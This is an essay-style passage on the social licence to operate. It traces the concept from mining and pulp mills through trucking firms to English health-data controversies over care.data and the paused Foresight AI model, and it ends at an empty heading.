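# The social licence to operate: from mining to the legitimacy of AI deployment

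## How mining companies came to speak of a social licence

A social licence to operate, or social licence, is the acceptance that a community or the wider public gives to an activity, beyond what the law requires. A company has a social licence to the extent that the people affected by its work tolerate or support it. No document records this acceptance, and a company can hold every permit and still lack it. Mining executives popularised the phrase in the late 1990s, and people have since applied it to fish farms, banks, paper mills, tourism and other activities.

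The Panguna copper and gold mine, on the island of Bougainville in Papua New Guinea, ran lawfully under an agreement with the government. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2021), recounts that it also harmed local rivers, threatened livelihoods and inflamed conflicts. In 1989 local landowners and their supporters sabotaged its power lines, and the mine closed even though no regulator had withdrawn its permission.

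Few refusals go that far. A mine's neighbours may block a road, go to court, or find allies abroad who can embarrass the company in front of its investors. Each of these is a lever, a means by which disapproval hurts an organisation. Used well, a lever can be enough for local people to get projects "stopped dead", as The Northern Miner's *The value of ‘social licence’* puts it.

### Where the phrase came from

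Most histories credit the term to Jim Cooney, then director of international and public affairs at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. *The social license to operate* (2019), a conference paper on the term's spread, traces mining's use of it to a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997. Cooney argued there that a company needed the acceptance of people living nearby as well as its legal licence, meaning the permits, statutes and regulations under which it worked.

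The industry had just been through some bad years. In 1995 a waste dam failed at the Omai gold mine in Guyana and released cyanide into a river. In 1996 waste from the Marcopper mine, which Placer Dome part-owned, poured into the Boac river in the Philippines. That June the Australian company BHP settled out of court with landowners along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea, which its mine had loaded with sediment. Such conflicts had once gone largely unnoticed by the rest of the world. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) points to the communications revolution, which gave affected communities new ways to hurt a company's finances and reputation.

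*The Social Licence to Operate* (Breakey, 2023) describes Cooney as managing risk for companies in developing countries, where local people, sometimes with help from international campaign groups, could impose serious costs on a mine even when the central government supported it. CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada* reports his later view that a company seeks two things at once, a government permit and the support of local communities and their allies, and that without this support it can become mired in legal challenges.

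He did not invent the phrase, though. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, searched newspaper archives and academic databases and found it in a doctoral thesis about colleges, awarded in May 1996, in a speech by a Shell director that June, and in an August newspaper report on the head of National Australia Bank. In all three, the phrase appeared in passing, as if it were already familiar. In December 1996 Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, told a newspaper that any company needed a "social licence", or broad community consent, and that BHP had misjudged Ok Tedi. The company had known about and talked to the people who lived where the sediment was worst, but had not listened to them carefully enough.

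The shorter phrase "licence to operate" is older still. A British inquiry into the future of business, which the Royal Society of Arts ran from 1993 to 1995, used it fourteen times in its final report to mean public confidence in a company's conduct. Its programme director, Mark Goyder, told Vanclay that he got the idea in 1992 from Robert Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who said it was often used in the extractive industries (mining, oil and gas). So the term may have come from the industry in the usual story, but some years earlier and from someone else.

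By 2002 the phrase had appeared in *Breaking New Ground*, a large study of mining that the industry had commissioned from the International Institute for Environment and Development. The report conceded that many of the people mining companies dealt with every day distrusted them, and that the industry had failed to persuade some of them that it had a social licence in many parts of the world, but it did not define the term. Managers at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel had looked for a definition, found none and, as one of them told a newspaper in 1998, made up their own, "meeting social expectations beyond the law". Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton found something similar in pulp mills, where such expectations pushed managers to pollute less than their permits allowed.

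### A licence that nobody issues

Unlike a permit, a social licence has no issuer or written conditions. It also lacks the expiry date that most permits have. Justine Lacey of CSIRO describes it as under constant renewal and renegotiation, so a company that has one when its mine opens may later lose it, for example after a spill.

It is also unclear who grants a social licence. Stuart and colleagues report a long-running dispute over the word "licence", which suggests that a single community grants a single thing, when almost every project has several groups around it with different norms. Breakey distinguishes communities of place, such as people worried about their own waterways, from communities of interest, such as an international animal-welfare group, and asks whose acceptance counts. He also asks what to conclude when families desperate for work want a project and their neighbours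 want to protect the local ecology. No registrar rules on such questions. In Vanclay's view, open protest shows that a project lacks a licence, but the absence of protest does not mean that people have granted one.

Free, prior and informed consent is often confused with a social licence, but it is a separate idea, established in international law by the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and the International Labour Organization's Convention 169. According to Diantini, Pappalardo and colleagues (2020), in *Is this a Real Choice?*, it generally requires that indigenous communities receive adequate information about a project's risks and impacts before the project starts, and that nobody force or coerce their agreement. John Owen and Deanna Kemp (2014), who study mining's dealings with communities, note in passing that the term comes from human rights rather than from the industry.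 A social licence, by contrast, doesn't specify who must agree or when, and it gives nobody a right they can enforce. In practice the difference can be smaller. Diantini and colleagues describe continuing violations of the consent procedure in Latin America, which governments have often overlooked when a project was of national interest, as with oil in Ecuador.

An activity is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept it, and in the normative sense if they have good reason to accept it. Cooney originally used "social licence" descriptively, to tell companies about a fact they would have to reckon with. Breakey observes that the phrase has since taken on a moral meaning, so that a company *ought* to have a social licence before it operates. Cooney (2017) remarked in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* that opponents of mining now assert the need for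 one as an inviolable principle, and that many people might suppose the idea came from civil society.

In Breakey's summary, the philosopher Tim Dare argues that community acceptance is one factor among others and cannot itself settle whether anyone ought to approve a practice. This seems right. Residents may accept a mine because nobody told them about the arsenic in the water, or reject a harmless quarry because they dislike the owner.

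### Two attempts at measurement

Most attempts to measure social licence have measured the descriptive kind. Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier defined it in 2011 as the level of approval that a project, organisation or industry gets from its stakeholders. Stuart and colleagues adopt that definition because it is general enough to cover most of its rivals. Thomson and Boutilier's scale has four levels. At the lowest, stakeholders withhold or withdraw the licence. At the second, acceptance, they tolerate the project. At the third, approval, they support it, and at the highest, psychological identification, they see its future as tied to their own. Stakeholders must see the project as legitimate before they accept it and as credible before they approve of it, and identification requires full trust.

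Describing a social licence in levels is better than treating it as a yes or a no, because the strength of feeling varies so much around any mine. The scale is weakest at the step from the lowest level to the second. Diantini and colleagues note that some communities consider open dissent culturally inappropriate, and that others may still be forming a collective view. An observer who counts a lack of opposition as acceptance will put both kinds of community on the wrong level.

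Kieran Moffat and Airong Zhang asked instead what produces acceptance. Their model, published in 2014, drew on a survey in an Australian mining region and has four inputs:

- the mine's impact on social infrastructure, such as hospital capacity and the cost of housing;
- the quantity of contact between residents and company staff;
- the quality of that contact;
- procedural fairness, meaning whether residents think they have a reasonable voice in decisions.

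In the model, these inputs affect trust in the company, and trust affects acceptance. Procedural fairness was the strongest predictor of trust. The quality of contact also predicted trust, but the amount did not, so a company should expect little from holding more public meetings alone.

Later work mostly supports the emphasis on fairness. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the effect of procedural fairness on the social license to operate*, pooled ten studies published between 2008 and 2022 and found that fair procedure significantly raised acceptance of resource projects. The effect differed between developed and developing countries but not between mining and other industries. These results may not show that fairness causes acceptance, since residents who already like a mine may rate its consultations as fair for that reason.

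Diantini and colleagues tested a modified version of Moffat and Zhang's model in and around an oil concession in the Ecuadorian Amazon. They interviewed 53 people, among them village leaders, officials and company staff, and surveyed 346 residents of the concession's indigenous villages. Fairness mattered even more than in Australia. It was central to acceptance and approval as well as to trust, and the company's medical care, schooling and housing affected trust largely through fairness. But the villages depended on the company for those services, and the researchers concluded that the concept of a social licence may not properly apply unless a community is free to decline.

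Vanclay regards social licence as a metaphor that is useful for thinking about how a project stands with its neighbours, but "certainly not something that should be measured".

### A shield for companies or a veto for activists

Companies have a use for a score because disapproval is expensive. CSIRO cites a valuation in which failure to earn and keep community support cut a mining project's market value by up to 70 per cent, and a survey of 150 mining companies in which 44 per cent ranked social licence first among the risks of 2020. Critics see this commercial motive as the problem. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, read *Breaking New Ground* closely and found that social licence could not be separated from the industry's instinct for survival. They grant that the phrase raised the profile of social questions inside mining. Its main failure, in their view, is that it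 contains no shared plan for development and no way to restore the confidence of the communities that mining has affected. Companies continued to focus on their own risk when outsiders expected something else of them.

A company that thinks this way only needs to avoid costly trouble, whether or not the community consents. Stuart and colleagues describe how some firms confine the issues to the local level, marginalise dissent, manage their reputation and then claim to have a social licence. Poor or divided communities fare worst, since they may reject a project outright but have no way to put pressure on the company. Breakey adds that because the term is vague, an industry can easily cite a certificate and a recent town-hall meeting and declare that it has won the licence.

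There is some evidence that a lack of publicity and protest can substitute for consent. Dumbrell and colleagues (2021), in *How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence?*, compared case studies and identified a combination of conditions under which firms kept their social licence. These included economic benefits beyond the firm, adequate consultation, minimal media coverage, minimal public protest and the absence of well-defined, enforced private property rights. A firm can have low coverage and few protests because it treats people well or because it operates where it attracts little outside attention.

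Businesses have the opposite complaint. In Canada, opponents of pipelines and mines adopted "no social licence" as a slogan, and *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2020) argues that a term with no agreed meaning has come to dominate project reviews and threatens the rule of law. In Breakey's account of the reasoning, investors and producers need a stable legal order so they can plan, and public opinion can be fickle, ill-informed or self-interested. A vocal minority may present itself as the whole community. Implacable opponents have no obligation to negotiate or consider new evidence. Old industries also face less resistance than new ones because people are used to them.

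Policy Innovations' *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* calls the fear of a veto unfounded. It cites a World Resources Institute study of a project in the Philippines, where Shell may have avoided as much as $72 million in delay costs by working for the community's consent. Because that community agreed, the case is weak evidence of what happens when one refuses. The critics' own evidence is a better answer to the complaint, since it shows that a company can carry on despite a refusal where people lack leverage. Whether a social licence amounts to a veto or to nothing depends on what the people refusing it can do.

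Defenders of the concept can therefore say that it describes something real. Communities, including the landowners at Panguna, were already disrupting mines before Cooney used the phrase in Washington. Breakey adds that legal compliance may show only that the rules are weak, because companies can capture the regulators meant to oversee them and can afford litigation that scattered residents cannot. When the established ways of raising a concern have failed, people can appeal to their government by claiming that an industry has lost its social licence. Breakey thinks an elected government then owes them at least a more careful look at the industry's standards, regulation and actual performance.

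## What fourteen pulp mills showed about pressure beyond the law

Pulp mills are hard to ignore because they smell of sulphur, send up plumes of steam and discharge waste water into rivers and bays. In the 1980s, mills that bleached pulp with chlorine also released dioxins, toxic compounds that build up in the food chain. Mills sell a commodity in a competitive market that is only sometimes profitable, so a manager who wants money for pollution control that no law requires has to argue hard for it. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton chose the industry partly because this made it a demanding test of whether disapproval can change what a company does.

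Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, studied 14 pulp mills that used the same production technology, with seven in the United States, four in British Columbia and three in Australia and New Zealand. The mills faced similar engineering problems but had different neighbours and regulators. The researchers conducted about 70 interviews, mostly with mill managers, staff at company headquarters, regulators and activists. In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003), they compared the interviews with the mills' discharge records. They published a book, *Shades of Green*, the same year and a journal version of the first paper in 2004.

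The researchers chose eight of the mills for their location, three for an excellent environmental reputation, two for an average or poor one, and one because it shared an owner with two others. Because the sample was not random, its averages are a weak guide to the industry as a whole. The researchers also spoke to activists about only six of the mills, so much of the evidence on social pressure comes from managers explaining their own good behaviour.

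### Three licences

In the researchers' model, every mill has a legal, a social and an economic licence. The economic licence consists of what customers, lenders and investors demand, including an adequate return. Gunningham and colleagues found that the pressures on mills kept working through one another and that managers could often renegotiate the terms. They therefore thought earlier writers had oversimplified by treating regulation, markets and communities as separate "drivers" of a firm's behaviour.

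A social licence cannot be formally enforced, so people who disapprove of a mill usually have to work through the other two licences. For example, New Zealand's Resource Management Act let individuals make submissions on a mill's permit and challenge changes to it, which could delay new equipment for years. One manager recalled 169 submissions in 1994–95 and 32 speakers at the public hearings, and mills there reported becoming much more responsive to local concerns. Disclosure can have a similar effect. British Columbia periodically published a scorecard of mills' environmental performance and major infringements, and managers worked to stay off it because they found the public less forgiving than the regulators.

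Residents and campaigners can in turn change a mill's legal licence by pressing politicians for tighter rules and by influencing how officials apply existing ones. One Australian regulator seemed to prosecute only when an incident drew enough complaints. One company accepted a waste-water permit it disliked because residents already suspected a secret deal, while every other pulp company in the state appealed. Good relations can also help a mill in its dealings with regulators. When one mill and its regulators disagreed over the clean-up of a contaminated site, environmental groups took the mill's side, and its manager thought the resulting settlement saved millions of dollars.

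Boycotts and bad publicity turn disapproval into lost sales. At a European port, Greenpeace members painted a 100-metre slogan on the hull of a ship carrying Canadian pulp and lumber. The slogan named the companies involved, and at least one of them then faced a boycott threat.

Some managers spoke of goodwill as a bank balance. The researchers call this reputation capital, the trust that a company builds up with neighbours, regulators and campaigners and can draw on after a spill or when it needs a permit. One company had so much that local people reacted with hostility when Greenpeace considered a campaign there, and the group moved on to easier targets. A mill whose manager described its account as empty or "in deficit" met so much opposition to a new waste dump that it faced having to barge the waste to a distant site. This trust is a reward for good conduct, but it may also protect a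 mill from outsiders who know something the neighbours don't.

### Spending that no law required

For nine mills in the United States and Canada, the researchers could compare discharges in 1998 and 1999 with permit limits. On average, the mills discharged 38 per cent of what their permits allowed for biological oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste, and 36 per cent for suspended solids. Both figures appear in the 2002 paper and the 2003 article. The mills varied widely, from 18 to 85 per cent of the limit for organic waste.

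These averages are weaker evidence of a social licence than they seem, because fear of the regulator alone could lead mills to do better than the law requires. Treatment systems break down, so engineers build in a margin of safety, much as a motorist might drive 5 mph below the limit on a well-policed road.

Odour is a better example. A mill in British Columbia spent $13 million (possibly Canadian dollars) on odour control that the law did not require, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. Its staff said the aim was "to pacify the community". A mill in Georgia gave in to pressure over the colour of its waste water, which its permit did not cover. Managers at a third mill, visible from a busy highway, thought it worth paying for condensers to deal with a plume that was 99.5 per cent water. Neighbours often had different priorities from regulators, who tended to rank smells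 low because they did little demonstrable harm to health or ecosystems.

Kagan and colleagues then compared two mills in Washington State that answered to the same laws and agencies. One stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices, and several environmental groups watched it closely. Its environmental manager met most of them two or three times a month and, after a violation, phoned the regulator and then the campaigners. The other mill was the main employer in a small company town, miles from the nearest large city, where most complaints came from owners of expensive holiday homes. The city mill discharged waste with an oxygen demand of about 1,270 kilograms a day, compared with about 4,730 for the company-town mill, even though the company-town mill had the larger and financially stronger parent. The city mill's reputation also helped it with the state regulator,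 which gave it 18 months to write a report on controlling dioxin but set the other mill three deadlines within ten months.

Other differences between the two mills complicate the comparison. The company-town mill ran a dirtier process, so its figure is an estimate of what it would have discharged without that process. Its managers also ranked last on the researchers' scale of environmental commitment, while the city mill's managers tied for first. The city mill had opened up to activists only after a change of management.

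A second pair avoids that problem. The mill beside the highway, in British Columbia, polluted far less than a more isolated mill in Georgia whose managers had the same score for commitment. But the Canadian mill also had a much newer treatment plant, because coastal mills there had not needed one until the 1990s, some two decades after American mills. The two pairs suggest that social pressure matters but don't isolate its effect.

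### Protest, regulation and customers in British Columbia

In November 1988 dioxins turned up in shellfish near a British Columbian mill that the researchers call SH. Activists protested against the mill and its parent company, and by 1989 SH was spending C$1 billion on modernisation and expansion, including measures against dioxin. That year the province tightened its limits on other pollutants and raised its fines. In 1991 it ordered mills to eliminate chlorinated organic discharges by the end of 2002. Greenpeace meanwhile organised a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, and some of SH's customers began asking for chlorine-free products. Chlorinated discharges from mills across the province ranged from 0.6 to 6 kilograms per ton of pulp in 1991, and from 0.2 to about 0.7 in 1998.

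It is hard to say which of these pressures reduced discharges. Gunningham and colleagues note that discharges fell far less in the United States, which had no such rule. But American mills also exported less to Europe, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rule from that of customer pressure. Protest had also helped to produce both the rule and the customer pressure.

SH began rebuilding before the 1991 rule existed, and its chlorinated discharges that year were already the lowest of any mill of its type in the province. So the rule cannot have started the change there, although managers may have expected one.

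A mill in Georgia is better evidence because the province's rule did not cover it. It made nappies, and its European customers were worried about dioxin in them. Its chlorinated discharges were the lowest in the study, at 0.10 kilograms per ton. So customer pressure could be enough to cut discharges, at least for a firm with such a sensitive product. For most of British Columbia's mills, nobody knows how far discharges would have fallen without the rule. Most likely, protest started the process and regulation extended it to mills that campaigners and customers had not singled out.

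The study found that the largest cuts in water pollution came from expensive investments, such as treatment plants and the switch from elemental chlorine to chlorine dioxide. Mills mostly made these investments in response to rules that were in force or on the way. Under a rule, each firm can expect its competitors to spend the money too.

American mills performed no better on average than the others, though American regulators had a reputation for demanding immediate compliance and imposing heavy penalties. Kagan and colleagues attribute the large long-term improvement to regulation, and much of the remaining difference between mills to social pressure and management. But a later review, *Environmental Regulation in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, describes communities' influence as "relatively modest".

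### What has to be in place

Disapproval changes a mill's behaviour only under certain conditions, which Gunningham and colleagues describe. People must first notice the harm. Advances in chemistry made it possible to detect low levels of dioxin in mill waste, but the discovery set off a campaign only because the public had already heard that dioxin was dangerous. The people affected must then organise, agree on a demand and express it in a way that others take seriously, which is harder in poor or disorganised communities.

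Officials also have to be willing to respond. At an asbestos mine that Gunningham had studied earlier, the regulators were so close to the company that they warned it of inspections, and complaints achieved nothing even though dust levels grossly exceeded the limit. One Canadian pulp mill left unsightly effluent drying on a riverbank despite strong local criticism. The regulators agreed with the company that the effluent did little harm, and the critics had no way to hurt the company.

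Consumers can substitute for officials, but only with some harms. Greenpeace could rouse shoppers against chlorine bleaching because the nappies, coffee filters and tampons they bought contained dioxin. A boycott is much harder to organise when the harm stays at the factory.

The company must also be able to bear the cost. SH, which had responded thoroughly to the protests, went on to make pulp without any chlorine. The paper was cream instead of white and cost more to make, and customers would not pay extra for it. As losses mounted, the company replaced its managing director and the mill went back to using some chlorine. It remained one of the cleanest mills in the study, but managers elsewhere saw it as an example of what not to do.

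Champion, an American paper company outside the sample, spent $1 billion on environmental technology and systems, including $330 million at one mill in North Carolina. The mill's chlorinated discharges fell far below the level that regulators eventually required. By then pulp prices had dropped, and the mill had heavy capital costs. In 1999 Champion sold it to an investment fund and the mill's employees and managers.

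### Managers who listen and managers who fight

Companies could respond to similar pressure in opposite ways. Greenpeace activists climbed one company's headquarters and hung a banner, which company officials described as a wake-up call. The company hired a prominent former regulator and set environmental goals for all its mills. Organic discharges from its mill in the study fell by about two-thirds between 1990 and 1996. A New Zealand mill responded to a Greenpeace campaign with court injunctions and its own publicity campaign. That mill had the worst record in the sample for both organic waste and suspended solids.

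Kagan and colleagues treat managers' attitudes as shaping how a mill responds to outside pressure. They sorted the mills into types, from "reluctant compliers", who did the minimum and took short cuts, to "true believers", who thought protecting the environment was right. To avoid bias, they rated the mills before analysing the pollution data. Average organic discharges fell with each step towards "true believer", from about 4,700 kilograms a day to about 1,300, and attitude predicted pollution much better than jurisdiction or company size did.

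A sample of 14 mills can't settle much. Only one mill was a full reluctant complier, and the researchers had too few cases to separate attitude from other causes statistically. Firms with better profit margins in the early 1990s also tended to show more commitment later, so the scale may partly reflect what firms could afford. But two mills that struggled financially throughout the decade were true believers.

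Rorie (2013) tested the model on individual decisions in a dissertation, *Testing the Influence of Various "Licenses" in Motivating Corporate Environmental Behavior*. Environmentally minded business people read randomly generated scenarios in which a manager broke environmental rules or exceeded them, and estimated how likely they would be to do the same. Their answers gave mixed support to the idea that the three licences drive such choices, and more support to the idea that people weigh the costs and benefits to themselves. Rorie also pooled earlier studies of firms' behaviour and found further evidence that outside pressure affects offending. This gives the model some support, but only on breaking the law, and the pulp study's most distinctive claim was about firms doing more than the law requires.

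### Firms that few people notice

Pulp mills were a hard test of social pressure because money was short, though it helped that everybody could see them. In *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009), the same researchers studied an industry of small, inconspicuous firms. They interviewed officials at 16 small and medium-sized trucking companies in California and Texas in 2006. California's air regulator estimated that diesel vehicles caused 4,500 excess deaths a year in the state, yet no community or environmental group had ever singled out any of the 16 companies over pollution. Most of the complaints the companies received were about noise and stones that broke windscreens. When asked about the industry's effects on health and the environment, two of the 16 officials mentioned respiratory illness and one mentioned cancer.

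Some of these firms still did more than the law required, but for commercial reasons. Long-haul companies bought newer, cleaner trucks because a breakdown far from home is expensive. Their drivers often undid part of the environmental benefit by leaving engines running to heat or cool the cab while they slept.

Small manufacturers look much the same. In *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, Lynch-Wood and Williamson (2015) drew on interviews with the owners and managers of 110 small and medium-sized firms and found that social pressure was generally weak and regulation essential. The exceptions usually involved someone with a narrow interest pressing a firm on a particular issue, and the firm tended to respond with a cheap and easy change. In *Motivating Management*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham found that the threat of enforcement worried small and medium-sized electroplating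 and chemical firms far more than large ones.

The trucking study suggests that social pressure matters more where the law is demanding, though it might seem to have more to add where the law is weak. Thornton and colleagues argue that demanding rules make the public more aware of the harm and give neighbours and journalists an authoritative standard to hold a firm to, often along with published emissions figures. Governments had imposed few such rules on truckers, partly because a rapid ban on old engines would have bankrupted thousands of small businesses.

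Campaigners did find one way to put pressure on the trucking industry, at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where hundreds of old trucks often sat idling. They protested mainly against the ports. Port officials realised that environmental groups would oppose any further expansion unless the ports dealt with truck emissions, and in October 2008 the ports banned trucks from 1989 or earlier.

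## English health records, from care.data to the Foresight AI model

In February 2014, opposition from patients and doctors halted care.data, a national programme to collect records from family doctors in England. The programme had Parliament's authority, and its public information campaign had been running for only a few weeks. The opposition arose even though few patients see where their medical records go after an appointment. In trucking, by contrast, harm that nobody noticed brought hardly any complaints.

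### The care.data programme

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 set up the national Health and Social Care Information Centre, with the power to obtain identifiable patient records from general practices, the family doctors' surgeries of the National Health Service (NHS). Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, describe how care.data was to use this power. Software would collect data every month on most routine consultations. NHS contracts obliged practices to hand the data over unless a patient opted out by registering a refusal to have their records used for anything other than their own care. NHS England, which ran the programme, gave it six aims. Five concerned the quality and running of health care, and the sixth was economic growth, which NHS England hoped to achieve by making the country the obvious place to do health services research.

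Supporters of such a scheme had some reason to expect acceptance. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences had argued that the bodies guarding medical records were stricter than the public wanted. Carter and colleagues read this as a claim that the social licence allowed more than officials did when they applied the rules. In mining, by contrast, a mine's neighbours usually want more than the law requires. But most of the evidence of public support for using medical records came from people who had agreed to join a particular study, often about an illness they had. Carter and colleagues doubt that we can infer much from it about support for a scheme that takes everyone's records by default, for research that nobody can specify in advance.

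NHS England announced the scheme in a leaflet called "Better Information Means Better Care". It was sent to households rather than named patients and could easily be mistaken for junk mail. The name care.data appeared only where the leaflet directed readers to a website. The leaflet described the benefits of sharing information but none of the risks, although the Information Centre had acknowledged a small risk that somebody could recognise patients with rare diseases. It didn't make clear who would get the data or on what terms, and it included no opt-out form.

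The suspension was supposed to last six months, but the programme never recovered and closed in 2016. Carter and colleagues attribute the suspension to overwhelming public and professional concern. They do not say how many patients opted out, so it is unclear from their account how much patients' refusals added to doctors' objections.

### Three failures and three conditions

Carter and colleagues think care.data failed to secure a social licence for three reasons. The first is that it gave people little reason to trust it. Even volunteers in medical studies pay little attention to the details of consent forms, which serve mainly as a sign that somebody is running the study properly. So the gaps in the leaflet probably did more harm by making the scheme look careless than by leaving people uninformed. GPs (family doctors) received no extra time or money to explain the scheme.

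The scheme also broke with what patients expect of their doctor. To explain this, the paper supplements the corporate literature, which it represents with the pulp-mill study, with the work of Everett Hughes. Hughes, an American sociologist writing in the 1950s, argued that society grants certain occupations a licence to do particular things, and that their members then claim a mandate to define proper conduct in their work. Patients tell a GP about an abortion or a drinking problem because they expect the GP to keep it confidential. On Hughes's account that permission belongs to the profession, and it is hard to see why Parliament's approval should transfer it to a national database.

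The third failure was doubt about whether the scheme served the public good. People who give their data to research generally expect it to improve the care of others. NHS England had linked research to economic growth and had not made clear what companies could do with patients' records. Many patients already distrusted commercial interests, and some critics worried that insurers would get access to the records.

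The paper's three conditions for a social licence are based on these failures: reciprocity, which starts with two-way communication; non-exploitation; and service of the public good. The last condition allows profit-making, provided people are confident that someone will hold researchers and other data users to account. Carter and colleagues call the conditions necessary "and hopefully sufficient".

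Carter and colleagues have not shown either. Their paper interprets a single case and doesn't test the concept of a social licence. It reports no survey of the people who objected, and a simpler explanation, such as GPs' anger at losing control of their patients' records, might account for much of what happened. They point to Scotland, where a programme for linking health records worked within existing law, consulted the public and chose between consent, anonymisation and official authorisation case by case. But a comparison with one other country can't show which of the three failures caused care.data to fail.

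In *The social licence for data-intensive health research*, Muller, Kalkman and colleagues (2021) searched the biomedical literature and found only nine publications that discussed social licence. From these they defined it as an intangible permission from society that lets researchers collect, use and share health data because their activities are trustworthy. They treat it as a moral requirement and, like Lacey on mining, think it needs constant renewal. Their main practical proposal is co-creation, in which patients and other members of the public help from the start to write the rules for using data, instead of commenting on rules experts have already drawn up.

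Muller and colleagues' definition conflicts with what they say elsewhere in the paper. They explain "trustworthy" as meaning that people trust the activities to fit their values, which makes the licence descriptive, a matter of what people happen to accept. But they also insist that trust makes sense only if an organisation has first earned it, which makes the licence normative. A popular but careless database would have a licence in the first sense but not the second. They also suggest that researchers with a good reputation can assume they have permission to reuse data, which is similar to what care.data's planners assumed about patients' goodwill.

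### A model trained on 57 million people's records

Foresight is a generative AI model that predicts a patient's next medical event from their earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London had built an earlier version with data from two NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. In May 2025 they announced a pilot covering all of England. They were training the model on records of 57 million people and hoped it would predict hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses early enough for doctors to intervene, according to *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, from the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the project, puts the training data at about eight billion events from eight datasets.

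The NHS had de-identified the records by removing names and other direct identifiers, though people may still be recognisable from what remains. Some of the records came from GP data that the NHS began collecting in 2020 for work on Covid-19.

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) have a joint committee on GPs' computer systems. It said nobody had told it about this use of the data. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes and shared the data "in line with patients' expectations". The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. RCGP (2025) added that GPs,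 as data controllers (those who decide how personal data is used and are legally responsible for it), wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond its scope.

NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, but defended the safeguards. According to its fullest answer, reported in Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), the researchers worked under a data sharing agreement that a GP advisory group had reviewed. They could access the data only inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a closed computer system, and NHS staff had to check any results before they left it. The researchers had also said that the technology companies supporting the project could not see the data or the model, and that members of the public had helped approve and shape the work.

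NHS England and the doctors may both have been right about the advisory group. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) is a complaint to the ICO by medConfidential, which campaigns for medical confidentiality. It cites minutes in which the advisory group discussed the wider research programme in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, and medConfidential found no mention of an AI model in any of the minutes. So the GPs' representatives had probably reviewed an agreement for Covid research, and others later approved Foresight under it without the GPs' knowledge.

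The complaint mostly blames Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research charity whose data science centre ran the wider programme and approved projects through an internal board. According to medConfidential, NHS England responded to the row by ending this arrangement and sending HDR UK's pending projects to its own independent advisers, who at first declined to support most of them. Eight later won approval after their teams rewrote the applications, but HDR UK never submitted Foresight.

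### The dispute over whether it was lawful

The first dispute is over whether the records were still personal data. MedConfidential gives the example of a woman with three or more children. The NHS had removed the children's dates of birth, but the dates of her maternity care remained, and the combination of those dates is almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who recognised her from it could read the rest of her linked history. NHS England's safeguards make this unlikely, but they don't make the data anonymous, even though a minister described it that way in the project's press release.

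It is harder to say whether Foresight counted as Covid research. The researchers' announcement described the model as "currently restricted to Covid-related research", and Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* also reported the restriction. But the announcement promoted the model as a way to predict heart attacks and plan services across the NHS. A model of general health can help with Covid research because the virus affects people with other illnesses differently, but by that reasoning almost any medical project would qualify.

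In August 2026 the team published a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes it at length in an attack on HDR UK's leadership. By the time of the pause, the team had trained several versions of the model, used them to predict "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes" and run a first evaluation. It had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. These outcomes support the researchers' account that this was a Covid project, though "indirect" could cover many outcomes.

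MedConfidential has asked what the 2025 claims about Foresight were based on if nobody outside the team had seen a checked result, and it repeats the question in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). The criticism is only partly fair, because the researchers had mostly written about what the model "could" do, which is normal for a pilot. But an official NHS case study stated that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery", a claim that needed evidence.

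The available account of the ICO's conclusion comes from medConfidential, which is hardly neutral. By its account, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions about the data. The ICO accepted that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, which removed the basis of the complaint. The ICO also accepted that Foresight was a Covid project, because NHS England had taken HDR UK's word for it, but found that HDR UK had not followed NHS England's rules. MedConfidential says that the investigation report does not seem to be public. When somebody requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about the model, the ICO withheld part of it (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

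MedConfidential argues that the preprint contradicts what HDR UK told the ICO, since it credits a senior HDR UK researcher with having "coordinated approvals" and directs anyone who wants the data to HDR UK first. Neither detail proves much, because an organisation can handle requests without deciding them. The data science centre's written procedures are better evidence, as they state that its board decides whether to approve each project.

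Foresight is a less clear example of a missing social licence than care.data. Carter and colleagues call care.data "perfectly lawful", though they did not set out to analyse the law in depth and they mention critics who thought it eroded the right to a private life. On their reading, care.data failed despite having a legal licence. But according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*, the doctors' committee had written to NHS England to challenge Foresight's lawfulness, so the pause may have been ordinary caution about data protection law.

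Still, NHS England stopped the work because the doctors objected, before anyone had found it unlawful. In 2026 the government issued a new direction that allowed researchers to reuse the pandemic records for other purposes, which may have removed one legal obstacle. The project remains paused, and nobody knows whether the independent advisers would now support it, because HDR UK has not put it to them.

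### What patients and doctors can refuse

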